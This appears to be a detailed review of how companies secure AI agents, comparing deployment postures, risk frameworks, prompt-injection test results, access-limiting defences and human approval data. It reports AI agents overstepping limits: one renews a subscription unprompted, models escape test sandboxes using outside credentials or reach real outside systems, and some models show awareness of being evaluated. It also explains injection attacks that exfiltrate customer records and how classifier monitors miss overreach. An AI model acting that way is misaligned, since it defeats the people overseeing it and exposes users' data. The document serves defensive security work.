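Clinton's worked example is Anthropic's emergency-response agent, which later recruited a second agent to write a fix. He says it read only the company's own logs and chat, so none of its input was untrusted. It could write only new documents and chat messages. The worst outcome his team could come up with was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted chat channel. Anything unexpected would show up in the monitoring system within minutes.

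The answer on untrusted content may be too generous, because logs of an online service often record text that outsiders supply, such as the web addresses they request. By Clinton's definition, an attacker could write that text. He also overstates the safety of an agent that reads nothing untrusted when he says it has almost no agent-specific risk. No attacker prompted the invoice agent to try to renew a subscription, or the emergency agent to ask for help. After that event, the worst case also included a log line ending up in a proposed code change. It therefore seems safer to answer all four questions even when the inputs look clean, and to answer them again after a model upgrade.

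Clinton prefers two identity arrangements. An agent with one fixed job gets its own narrow account, while an office agent such as Cowork uses an employee's credentials and the employee is accountable for what it does. He warns against letting an agent use a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. A scheduled Cowork task does this whenever it runs before its owner gets to work. OpenAI is stricter, saying companies must not treat an agent's identity as the same as an employee's. Separate identities make investigations easier because the records show who did what. Clinton's approach is simpler to administer and probably adequate while the employee is present, but I would not extend it to unattended work without at least telemetry that marks each action as the agent's.

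### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI assesses a deployment with three measures. The reachable surface is everything within the agent's reach, including the records and systems it can open, what it can do in them and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

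For the invoice agent, the reachable surface includes the vendor records and the payment system. A list of approved vendors and a payment limit reduce the effective blast radius to modest payments to known companies. The maximum completed effect is still a renewed contract, because no independent decision comes between the agent's proposal and the payment. A company that looked only at the amount of money at risk would miss the renewal.

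A tool's score depends heavily on what counts as an independent decision. Instructions to the model don't count, and OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Cowork's Automatic mode is a borderline case, because its classifier is more than advisory and can block an action, but it is still a model checking another model's work. On a strict reading, only a person's approval, a fixed rule or the removal of a tool lowers the maximum completed effect. Any write tool left on in Automatic mode would then score the same under Controlled as under Open. The strict reading makes sense for payments and outside messages, which are hard to take back, but it is stricter than necessary for saving a file that anyone can delete.

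The two frameworks overlap but differ in emphasis. Clinton's reviewers begin by asking who can influence the agent, which OpenAI covers only in a list of supplementary questions. OpenAI's maximum completed effect identifies the exact point where a person should step in, which none of Clinton's questions does directly.

### The customer-case agent

Suppose a support employee runs OpenAI's customer-case agent, which summarises cases and drafts replies, in Cowork, through a connector to the company's case system.

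Customers write the support cases, so the agent routinely reads untrusted content. Each Cowork user authorises a connector with their own account, so the agent acts under the employee's identity and can read every record the employee can open. In many support departments, that includes every customer's records. Blocking the connector's write tools doesn't reduce this access. The company has to narrow the employee's permissions in the case system to limit what the agent can read.

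The worst harm the agent can do on its own depends on its other tools. If the company has blocked sending and turned off the browser, web access and egress, the agent can do nothing more consequential than save a draft. A hurried employee might still send a draft that contains a false promise or another customer's details. If the browser is on, an attacker could hide an instruction in a case telling the agent to enter customer records into a form on the attacker's website.

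Both frameworks therefore support Controlled, with sending blocked and the other exits closed. Lockdown would also prevent the leak, but staff would lose useful help that the company can provide at fairly low risk. Open doesn't work for this agent because employees could add an exit themselves, perhaps for another task, without realising that it changes the risk of this one.

Letting the agent send its own replies would change the answer. Restricting replies to the address on the case helps only if the agent can read no records except that customer's, because the attacker may be the customer. Someone could open a case, hide in it an instruction to include other people's records, and receive them in the reply. With both limits, automatic answers to routine questions might be acceptable, although OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent contacts customers at all.

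The kind of data matters as well. If the cases contained patient records, Anthropic's agreement wouldn't cover the connector, and the hospital would have to keep this agent turned off or give it local files instead. If the cases were employees' requests for desks and parking spaces, the Open posture could be reasonable.

### Scores and maturity levels

Other frameworks assign each agent a level. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts agents into four scopes. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises these scopes and then proposes changes. In Scope 1, a person starts a fixed, read-only process. In Scope 2, the agent can make changes, but a person approves every action. In Scope 3, a person starts the task and the agent completes it alone. In Scope 4, the agent also starts its own tasks, and people supervise only at a strategic level.

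Huang objects that this single scale mixes what an agent may do to data with how independently it does it. A fraud detector that searches transactions around the clock but can't change them has a lot of independence and little power, while the reverse is true of an agent that edits records only with approval. He therefore scores each agent from 1 to 3 on both dimensions and multiplies the two scores.

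| Access to data | People approve most actions | People approve high-risk actions | People review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Huang considers scores of 1 and 2 acceptable for most uses with standard controls. He wants closer monitoring for scores of 3 and 4, and the organisation's leadership must approve a 6. For a 9, he wants continuous validation and a second AI system overseeing the agent. He published the matrix under his own name on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose AI safety working group he co-chairs.

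Separating access from independence is an improvement because a company can then tighten one without changing the other. But Huang offers no incident data to show that an agent scoring 6 is twice as dangerous as one scoring 3, and the scores are inconsistent with his reasoning in at least one place. He writes that the fraud detector is "inherently lower risk" than a write-only agent whose every change a person approves, yet the fraud detector scores 3 and the write-only agent scores 2.

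The score can also miss a serious risk. The customer-case agent scores 3 if saving a draft counts as writing and 1 if it doesn't. Turning on the browser might not change either score, even though that setting decides whether customer records can reach an attacker. Huang lists data sensitivity as a factor to consider, but the score leaves out both that and the source of what the agent reads. The scores are useful for deciding the order in which to review a long list of agents, but they can't replace the questions about inputs and exits.

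The alert thresholds Huang suggests are also judgements. For the fraud detector, he proposes an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records, so an attacker could take up to 50,000 in a session without triggering it. A company would do better to base such limits on its own data on normal use.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* grades an organisation's controls on a separate five-level scale. At level 1, agents have blanket access to the available tools, and the model itself determines what it is allowed to do. At level 2, each agent has its own identity and limited permissions, and the company keeps a list of tools but relies on reviewers to enforce it. At level 3, all calls pass through a central gateway and tools come from a controlled register. At level 4, a policy outside the model blocks every call that nobody has expressly allowed, and people approve high-risk changes.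 Level 5 adds continuous testing and automatic checks for settings that have drifted.

These levels don't correspond neatly to postures. A Controlled deployment of Cowork resembles level 4 in that administrators can remove a tool whatever the model decides, but it falls short of level 2 because the agent works under an employee's identity instead of its own. AWS also names its own gateway product in the description of level 3, so the scale is partly a guide to buying from AWS. The scale's most useful test, which applies to any supplier, is whether software enforces the list of approved tools or the list is only a document. An organisation that calls itself Controlled but doesn't enforce its list with software is closer to Open than that label implies.

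Official guidance on agents is at an earlier stage than these vendor frameworks. OpenAI refers readers to an initiative to develop standards for AI agents and an analysis of public responses about agent security, both from the US standards institute NIST and its AI centre. Neither is a finished standard. NIST has an established document on zero trust, the principle that a system should check each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the company network. Both vendors agree with this principle. Clinton wants limits that hold whatever the model is capable of, and OpenAI wants the payment system or database to authorise each request itself, even when the agent has valid credentials. Zero trust supports removing tools and checking actions, but it doesn't determine which of the three postures a company should pick.

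### One posture or several

The main objection to choosing a single posture for an organisation is that the same company could easily run both the customer-case agent and the desk-booking agent, which call for different postures. The stricter posture would deny people useful tools for harmless work, and they may turn to personal accounts, while the looser one would allow the customer-case agent to leak customer records.

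A single posture is easier for employees to remember and for auditors to check. A small company with one kind of work and no security staff may make fewer mistakes with one strict set of rules than with five tailored ones. The case against a single posture gets stronger as the work becomes more varied.

The easiest refinement for an Enterprise customer is to set a posture for each group. Anthropic explains that the most restrictive setting applies to connector approvals, so a role can't loosen a rule set for the whole organisation. According to Harmonic Security, roles can likewise only restrict features that the organisation's main switch has enabled. To give one team a feature, an administrator therefore has to enable it for everyone and then withhold it from the other roles. An error in one of those roles leaves the feature on for people who shouldn't have it. Harmonic Security advises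 administrators to select each role's features individually so that roles don't pick up new features unnoticed.

Separate settings for each group add work quickly. A company with ten connectors of six tools each would make 60 decisions about tools for a single posture, and up to 240 if four groups had separate settings. It would also need to review each tool a supplier adds. Most decisions would be the same across groups, which reduces the work, but someone still has to find the few that differ. The example leaves out the browser and egress rules, which can't vary by group.

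Setting postures by group is also imprecise, because one employee may do work that calls for different postures. A support employee who handles customer cases in the morning may research competitors in the afternoon, and needs an agent that can't send data out for the first task and one that can browse the web freely for the second. Cowork lets employees organise their tasks into projects, but Anthropic provides no separate administrative controls for projects. A company that wants a posture for each workload can build a dedicated agent with its own account and a short list of tools, as Anthropic did for emergency response. This takes engineering effort, so it makes most sense for work that recurs often. For occasional work, the company has to rely on employees to switch off the tools they don't need.

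OpenAI goes further and recommends granting authority separately for each task. When an employee makes a request, the system creates a token that records who asked, which agent is working and what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. The resource checks the credentials again before acting, and the authority expires when the task ends. If the agent needs more authority, it pauses and asks for a new decision.

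In the customer-case example, the token would let the agent read one customer's records and save one draft. If the agent followed an instruction to fetch other customers' records, the case system would reject the request. This closes the gap left by a rule about addresses, and does so more precisely than any posture for a whole group could.

Someone has to define each task in advance, and the definition will sometimes be wrong. A customer may have two accounts, or a complaint may concern an order placed by a spouse. Suppose 500 cases arrive in a day and 4% need a record the token doesn't cover. That makes 20 wrongly refused requests, each of which interrupts an employee. If staff approve every exception, the limit soon protects nobody, but if they have to wait an hour for each approval, they may stop using the agent. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what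 evidence would justify an exception, so that they don't look for a way around the limit.

The technology is also unsettled. OpenAI cites a proposed internet standard for agent authorisation that is still an individual draft, and an older case system may have no way to issue a credential for a single customer. In the meantime, companies can combine the approaches by setting a strict default for everyone, loosening it for groups that need more access, and using per-task authority for the few agents that could do serious damage. Per-task authority works best for agents that do one narrow job thousands of times, because the company soon learns which refusals were mistakes and can correct the rule.

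## Experiments on attacks, narrower tool access and human review

The vendors' guides and frameworks are based mostly on judgement, but researchers have tested several of the individual controls that make up a posture. In most of these tests, they plant an attack where an agent will read it, then count how often the agent obeys it and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Prompt injection against current models

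AI developers publish a system card with each major model to report the tests they ran before release. The test closest to office work is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Anthropic ran the model inside Cowork in 129 web environments containing attacks by professional testers. Each environment got ten attempts, and in each attempt the agent was certain to come across the attack. An attempt counted as a success for the attacker only if a program in the environment confirmed it.

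Without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded when the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and 4.30% when it did not. None succeeded in Automatic mode, where an attack has to get past both a classifier that checks each action and probes that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

Harmonic Security quotes slightly different figures, 3.8% for Opus 5 and 17.6% for Opus 4.5, both before safeguards. Its Opus 5 figure is close enough to Anthropic's for any practical purpose. Its Opus 4.5 figure deserves more caution because the system card gives no results for that model.

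Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks a company will meet, which they aren't, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible with attacks working in up to 2.3% of environments, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Anthropic's result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

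Anthropic also reported results only for the bare model and for Automatic mode, leaving out the model with probes but no classifier. That condition matters most to a company choosing Manual mode, because every Cowork session uses the probes, whatever its permission mode. The rate for it is probably between 3.70% and zero.

Anthropic ran similar tests on coding and computer use. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models that reason before acting. The safeguards are probes alone for coding and computer use, and Automatic mode for the browser.

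| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser in Cowork, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

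Both models were most vulnerable in the browser, which partly supports the Controlled posture's rule that the browser stays off or is limited to a strict allowlist. The comparison between rows is rough, though, because the attackers differed. In the coding test, for example, an automated attacker had practised on earlier models, while in the computer-use test it practised directly on the test cases.

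The choice of model mattered at least as much. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. A company that lets employees switch models may therefore greatly alter its exposure without changing any posture setting. Two months later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warned that the new model was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

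Anthropic compared Opus 5 with OpenAI's models on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and an attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unintended payment. An attacker with one try succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. With 15 tries, the success rates were 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol.

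Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the conditions did not obviously favour its own models. It tested Claude without extra safeguards and the rival models through public services that may include some. The benchmark's fixed set of attacks is a larger problem. Anthropic warns in the same document that a model can do well on known attacks and still fail against new ones, so the benchmark is better for ranking models than for predicting how often an attacker would succeed.

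### How a small rate accumulates

Attackers rarely stop after one try. If each attempt has probability *p* of working and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Using Opus 5's browser rate of 3.7% as *p*, the chance over ten attempts is about 31%, so attacks should have succeeded in about 40 of the 129 environments.

The attacks succeeded in 11 environments. Most of the attacks never worked. The 3.7% success rate corresponds to about 48 successful attempts, so on average more than four in ten attempts succeeded in those 11 environments. Successes were even more concentrated in the computer-use test, where all of the roughly 15 against the unprotected model came in a single scenario.

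Earlier models show the same pattern. Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with strong attacks and found success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 for Opus 4.6 operating a screen. If those attempts were independent, success within 200 would be practically certain. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

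The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying similar things against a target that resists them. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, and an attack that works once is likely to work again. In the 11 environments where Opus 5 failed, attacks succeeded about 44% of the time. If a scheduled task read one such page every Monday without safeguards, the attacker's chance of at least one success within four weeks could be as high as 90%.

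The expected number of successes is easier to estimate because it doesn't require attacks to succeed or fail independently of one another. If agents at a large company read 1,000 planted attacks like those in Anthropic's test, about 37 would succeed without safeguards, whether the attacks were spread among many employees or concentrated on one malicious page. But companies don't know how many attacks their agents read. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

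### Tailoring access to each task

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to set limits for each task automatically. All are affiliated with Perplexity, an AI search company, and some also with Purdue or Rutgers universities. They wanted to avoid a common weakness of access rules, which judge each action separately. For example, if an agent is allowed to restart a service, an attacker can keep the service offline without breaking any rule by getting the agent to restart it repeatedly.

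RATION first sorts records of past tasks into a few categories, such as scheduling, and lists the tools that agents used for each category in ordinary runs. For each run, it also records the number of tool calls, the number of calls that changed data or contacted a third party, and the amount of text the model processed. It then sets a threshold for each of these measures that 95% of the ordinary runs stayed under.

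When a user makes a new request, a language model chooses the matching category and picks out any limits in the user's own words. A limit may be a permitted value (e.g. one recipient's address), a cap on a single action (e.g. $200 per transfer) or a cap on the total (e.g. three emails). The model does this before the agent reads any outside content, so instructions planted in that content can't change the policy. If no category matches, the agent gets every tool and the most generous thresholds, so unusual tasks have the weakest protection.

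Ordinary software then checks each tool call before it runs. If a call breaks one of the user's limits or needs a tool that isn't on the category's list, the software blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would push one of the counts over its threshold, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It also raises that threshold by half, for example from 8 to 12 after one warning and to 18 after two, so the thresholds slow a persistent agent down but don't stop it.

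RATION would work well for the sales analyst's Monday report. She names her manager as the recipient in her request, so it would block an email to anyone else without an administrator having to restrict the mail tool by hand.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four sets of test tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the hardest set, DTap, and the older GPT-4.1 for the rest. They chose these models partly because attacks still worked on them often enough to measure a difference. They built each task's policy only from the records of other tasks. The table compares results for RATION, no defence, and Tool Filter, which narrows the agent's list of tools for each task. The task columns show how many tasks the agent completed without an attack.

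| Test set | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: Tool Filter | Attacks: RATION | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: Tool Filter | Tasks: RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 29.0% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 56.8% | 80.0% |

On AgentDyn, where agents must adapt their plans as they go, Tool Filter stopped every attack but also prevented agents from completing any tasks. Crude narrowing can therefore make an agent nearly useless. In Goel's much smaller test, a better-chosen tool list prevented only one task in ten, which suggests that the loss depends on who draws up the list and how well they understand the work. A Controlled organisation whose administrators deliberately block the mail tool should lose far fewer tasks than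 were lost with Tool Filter.

RATION kept task completion close to the undefended level. Under attack, its agents completed more tasks than undefended ones, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably, presumably because fewer of them carried out the attacker's task instead. On DTap, one attack in six still succeeded.

The researchers also added RATION's rules one group at a time. On AgentDyn, the limits on individual actions in the user's request cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals lowered it to 9.1%, the category's tool list to 5.9%, and the thresholds to 1.4%. Most of the protection came from holding the agent to what the user had said. This is encouraging for precise requests like the analyst's, but a vague request like "sort out my inbox" gives RATION very little to enforce.

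Attackers succeeded more often when they tailored their text to RATION, with the rate in DTap's telecoms tasks rising from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks used altered tool descriptions, which the researchers had assumed nobody could tamper with. When they restored the genuine descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. Reviewing an MCP server once is therefore not enough if its supplier can later change the descriptions.

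RATION also reduced overreach when no attacker was involved. In one test, the user's request included a web address that led to a missing page. Undefended agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for instance by searching parts of the site nobody had asked them to visit. The rate fell to 25.0% with the best of the other defences and to zero with RATION. These percentages could come from as few as 12 runs, so they are only a promising sign.

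This protection requires more computing. On the telecoms tasks, RATION processed about a third more text than an undefended agent. A company would also need a good history of harmless runs for each kind of task, which a company that has just left Lockdown doesn't have.

### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

Even with a reviewed tool list, an agent may have a choice between a tool with limited authority and a more powerful one. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels showing each tool's privilege would lead agents to choose the less powerful one. They used 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark, each with six tools that could all complete the task. Three were standard, and three carried more authority than the task needed. For example, an agent could change an employee's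 manager through the normal personnel system, or write directly to the database and skip the checks.

The first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, and a second call worked. The powerful tools worked immediately. The researchers ran eight models on every scenario, once with no help, once with a label on each tool giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, once with an instruction to follow least privilege, and once with both. In a fifth run they replaced the labels with irrelevant response times, to check whether any effect came from the labels' content rather than from extra text.

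The table covers the five larger models. The first figure in each cell is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones. The second is the share it completed without using a powerful tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% / 18.8% | 19.1% / 21.5% | 9.9% / 39.5% | 2.9% / 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% / 3.9% | 5.7% / 5.7% | 5.0% / 18.8% | 0.9% / 30.7% |
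| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% / 5.5% | 5.5% / 14.2% | 3.9% / 19.9% | 1.7% / 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 50.9% | 2.4% / 52.4% | 1.5% / 68.9% | 0.0% / 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% / 11.9% | 1.1% / 14.7% | 0.7% / 30.0% | 0.9% / 20.0% |

Labels made most agents try the standard tools first, while irrelevant response times did not. But agents with labels often still used a powerful tool later. DeepSeek's agent used one at some point in 62.9% of scenarios without labels and 71.3% with them. The instruction increased safe completion more than labels did on all five models. Combining the two raised the rate further for three models, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5.2 and by a third for Claude.

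The instruction had an advantage in this test because it also told agents to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before turning to a stronger one. Every standard tool worked on the second call, so this advice was right in every scenario. It would help less in a workplace where the standard tool stays broken for hours.

Claude's low completion rate is also misleading. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often stating that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues counted this as a failure, but many administrators would welcome it.

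The instruction is the obvious place for a company to start, because it costs nothing and Harmonic Security already recommends adding defensive text to Cowork's global instructions. But neither instructions nor labels enforce anything, and the researchers say access limits are still necessary. Instructions and labels probably help most under Open, where employees add tools that no administrator has compared.

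### People as reviewers

None of these experiments had a person review the agent's tool calls before they ran. Anthropic tested Automatic mode but not users' decisions in Manual mode. Du and colleagues suggest that RATION could ask the user to confirm suspicious calls. In their tests, however, when a call crossed a threshold, RATION sent it back to the agent. The experiments can therefore show how well software limits work, but not how much protection an approval prompt adds.

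In Anthropic's study, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If office workers caught the same share of the actions in the browser test, their review would lower the attack success rate from 3.70% to about 3.2%. This is only a rough illustration because the two tests covered different work, and it may be too pessimistic. The sales analyst knows who her manager is and would probably notice a stranger's address on the report, while a tester reviewing commands for somebody else's project has much less context.

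Reviewers might do better with fewer prompts, and RATION's thresholds are one way to choose when to prompt them. By design, about 5% of harmless runs exceed each threshold. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% of harmless runs would exceed at least one, depending on how often the same run exceeds more than one. A company running 1,000 harmless tasks a day would therefore send reviewers 50 to 150 false alarms. That is far fewer than one prompt for every action, but enough that staff could easily get into the habit of clicking "allow".

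Better information might also help reviewers. OpenAI's advice on what to show them is plausible, and Parkinson and colleagues note that access-control systems have long shown people the drawbacks of powerful options. A natural next experiment would give human reviewers the same labels and measure how many harmful calls they catch and how many harmless ones they refuse. Both measures are needed because a reviewer who refuses every call would also catch every attack.

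Approving calls one at a time also doesn't address harm that builds up over many calls. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting accumulated actions and enforcing rules at the moment of each call as the two main unsolved problems. A person who approves the fortieth customer lookup of the day may not know about the previous 39. Software can easily keep that count, so it should probably track totals even where people approve individual actions.

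### From a tested control to a working posture

Injection tests always show the agent an attack, so they don't measure how many poisoned pages and messages agents would come across in a company. The number of successful attacks depends on this as well as on how often agents obey the attacks they read. The tests therefore miss an advantage of Controlled, which is that an agent restricted to ten approved sites will usually meet fewer attacks than one that can browse freely, even if both would obey the same share of them.

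The tests are even less informative about Open, because they end when the attack succeeds, and Open depends on how quickly staff then notice and respond. To test that, researchers would need to observe a security team on an ordinary working day, with its usual backlog of other alerts. Lockdown's drawbacks are that people hand less work to agents and may turn to personal accounts instead, and an experiment with a single approved agent can't measure either.

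Models may also behave differently in a test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping from it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But during testing, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

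Test environments are not always isolated from real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models under test had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. A company that tests a new posture on a copy of its systems should therefore check that the copy has no working credentials for the originals and no network route to them.

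## Usage data and surveys on approvals and unsanctioned use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on what people do with approval prompts in ordinary work, which the injection tests did not measure. Nearly all of the figures are for coding agents, especially Claude Code. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can read a command before approving it and can usually undo a bad edit, so the figures apply only loosely to an office agent such as Cowork.

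### Auto mode's error rates

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, a feature that uses a classifier to make these decisions.

Many calls never reach that classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review and reverse them. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder. A fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the calls the first one flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to win approval.

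| Calls tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

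The 0.4% comes from a large sample, but all of it was drawn from Anthropic's own staff. The 17% is about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those cases.

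In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it sometimes treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. The invoice agent's subscription renewal is the same kind of case, because an instruction to process invoices looks a little like permission to keep the invoicing software running. A classifier is probably weakest in cases like these.

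Anthropic's engineers concluded that auto mode was much better than running with no checks and arguably worse than careful manual review. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for Claude Code on most plans, reasoning that most manual review isn't careful. Paid testers had caught 13.6% of a set of planted commands, while auto mode's classifier had blocked 89% of them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

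The company's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the mode were no safer.

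In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The supporting data still come only from Claude Code.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to prove it.

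Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, of which ten are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless actions she doesn't want. A careless reviewer refuses 30 at random and will most likely catch none of the ten. Both approve 97% of the prompts, so telling them apart requires knowing which prompts each refused.

An approval rate reveals little about how good a reviewer is, because even a good reviewer approves nearly everything when nearly every request is harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether OpenAI's Codex may act outside its sandbox. This reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, a higher rate than among Claude Code's users, yet it refused 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test.

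The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the people using Claude Code may have changed.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so the same people can evidently be critical. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design rather than because she sees a danger, and a plan is far easier to judge than a line of shell script.

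The best evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as prompts accumulate, comes from the paid testers. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. However, fatigue can't explain why the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start. They had nothing of their own at risk, and some may not have understood what they were reading. On these figures, showing them fewer prompts would have kept their block rate at about 17% at best.

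Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that administrators should set a fixed boundary, rather than ask users to approve exceptions, where approval takes expertise the typical user lacks. It makes this point about Cowork, because an office worker, unlike a developer, can't be expected to know what a deletion command does. The argument seems right for shell commands but is less persuasive for an email to a named recipient, which the office worker can judge better than an administrator can.

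### Trust, habit or selection

People who have used Claude Code for longer let it do more without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

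Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. On this reading, new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users, who have come to trust the agent, let it work but keep watching and step in when something goes wrong.

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if users weren't watching for danger, though. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but without prompts, the user can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Other users had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the reasons were mostly about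 getting work done.

Selection probably matters too. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average almost five sessions a day to reach 750. Such people surely differ from those who tried the product ten times, and many may have been inclined to approve everything from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that new users start with default settings that require them to approve each action, so part of the change is users finding the settings.

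Habit would also produce this curve, since someone who has clicked "allow" many times may switch the prompts off because they have become a nuisance. Anthropic could test two of the explanations by following individual accounts. If people grant autonomy because the agent has proved reliable, the same user should approve more freely for tasks it has done well, and become stricter after it fails. If selection is responsible, the heavy users should already have been approving automatically in their first few sessions.

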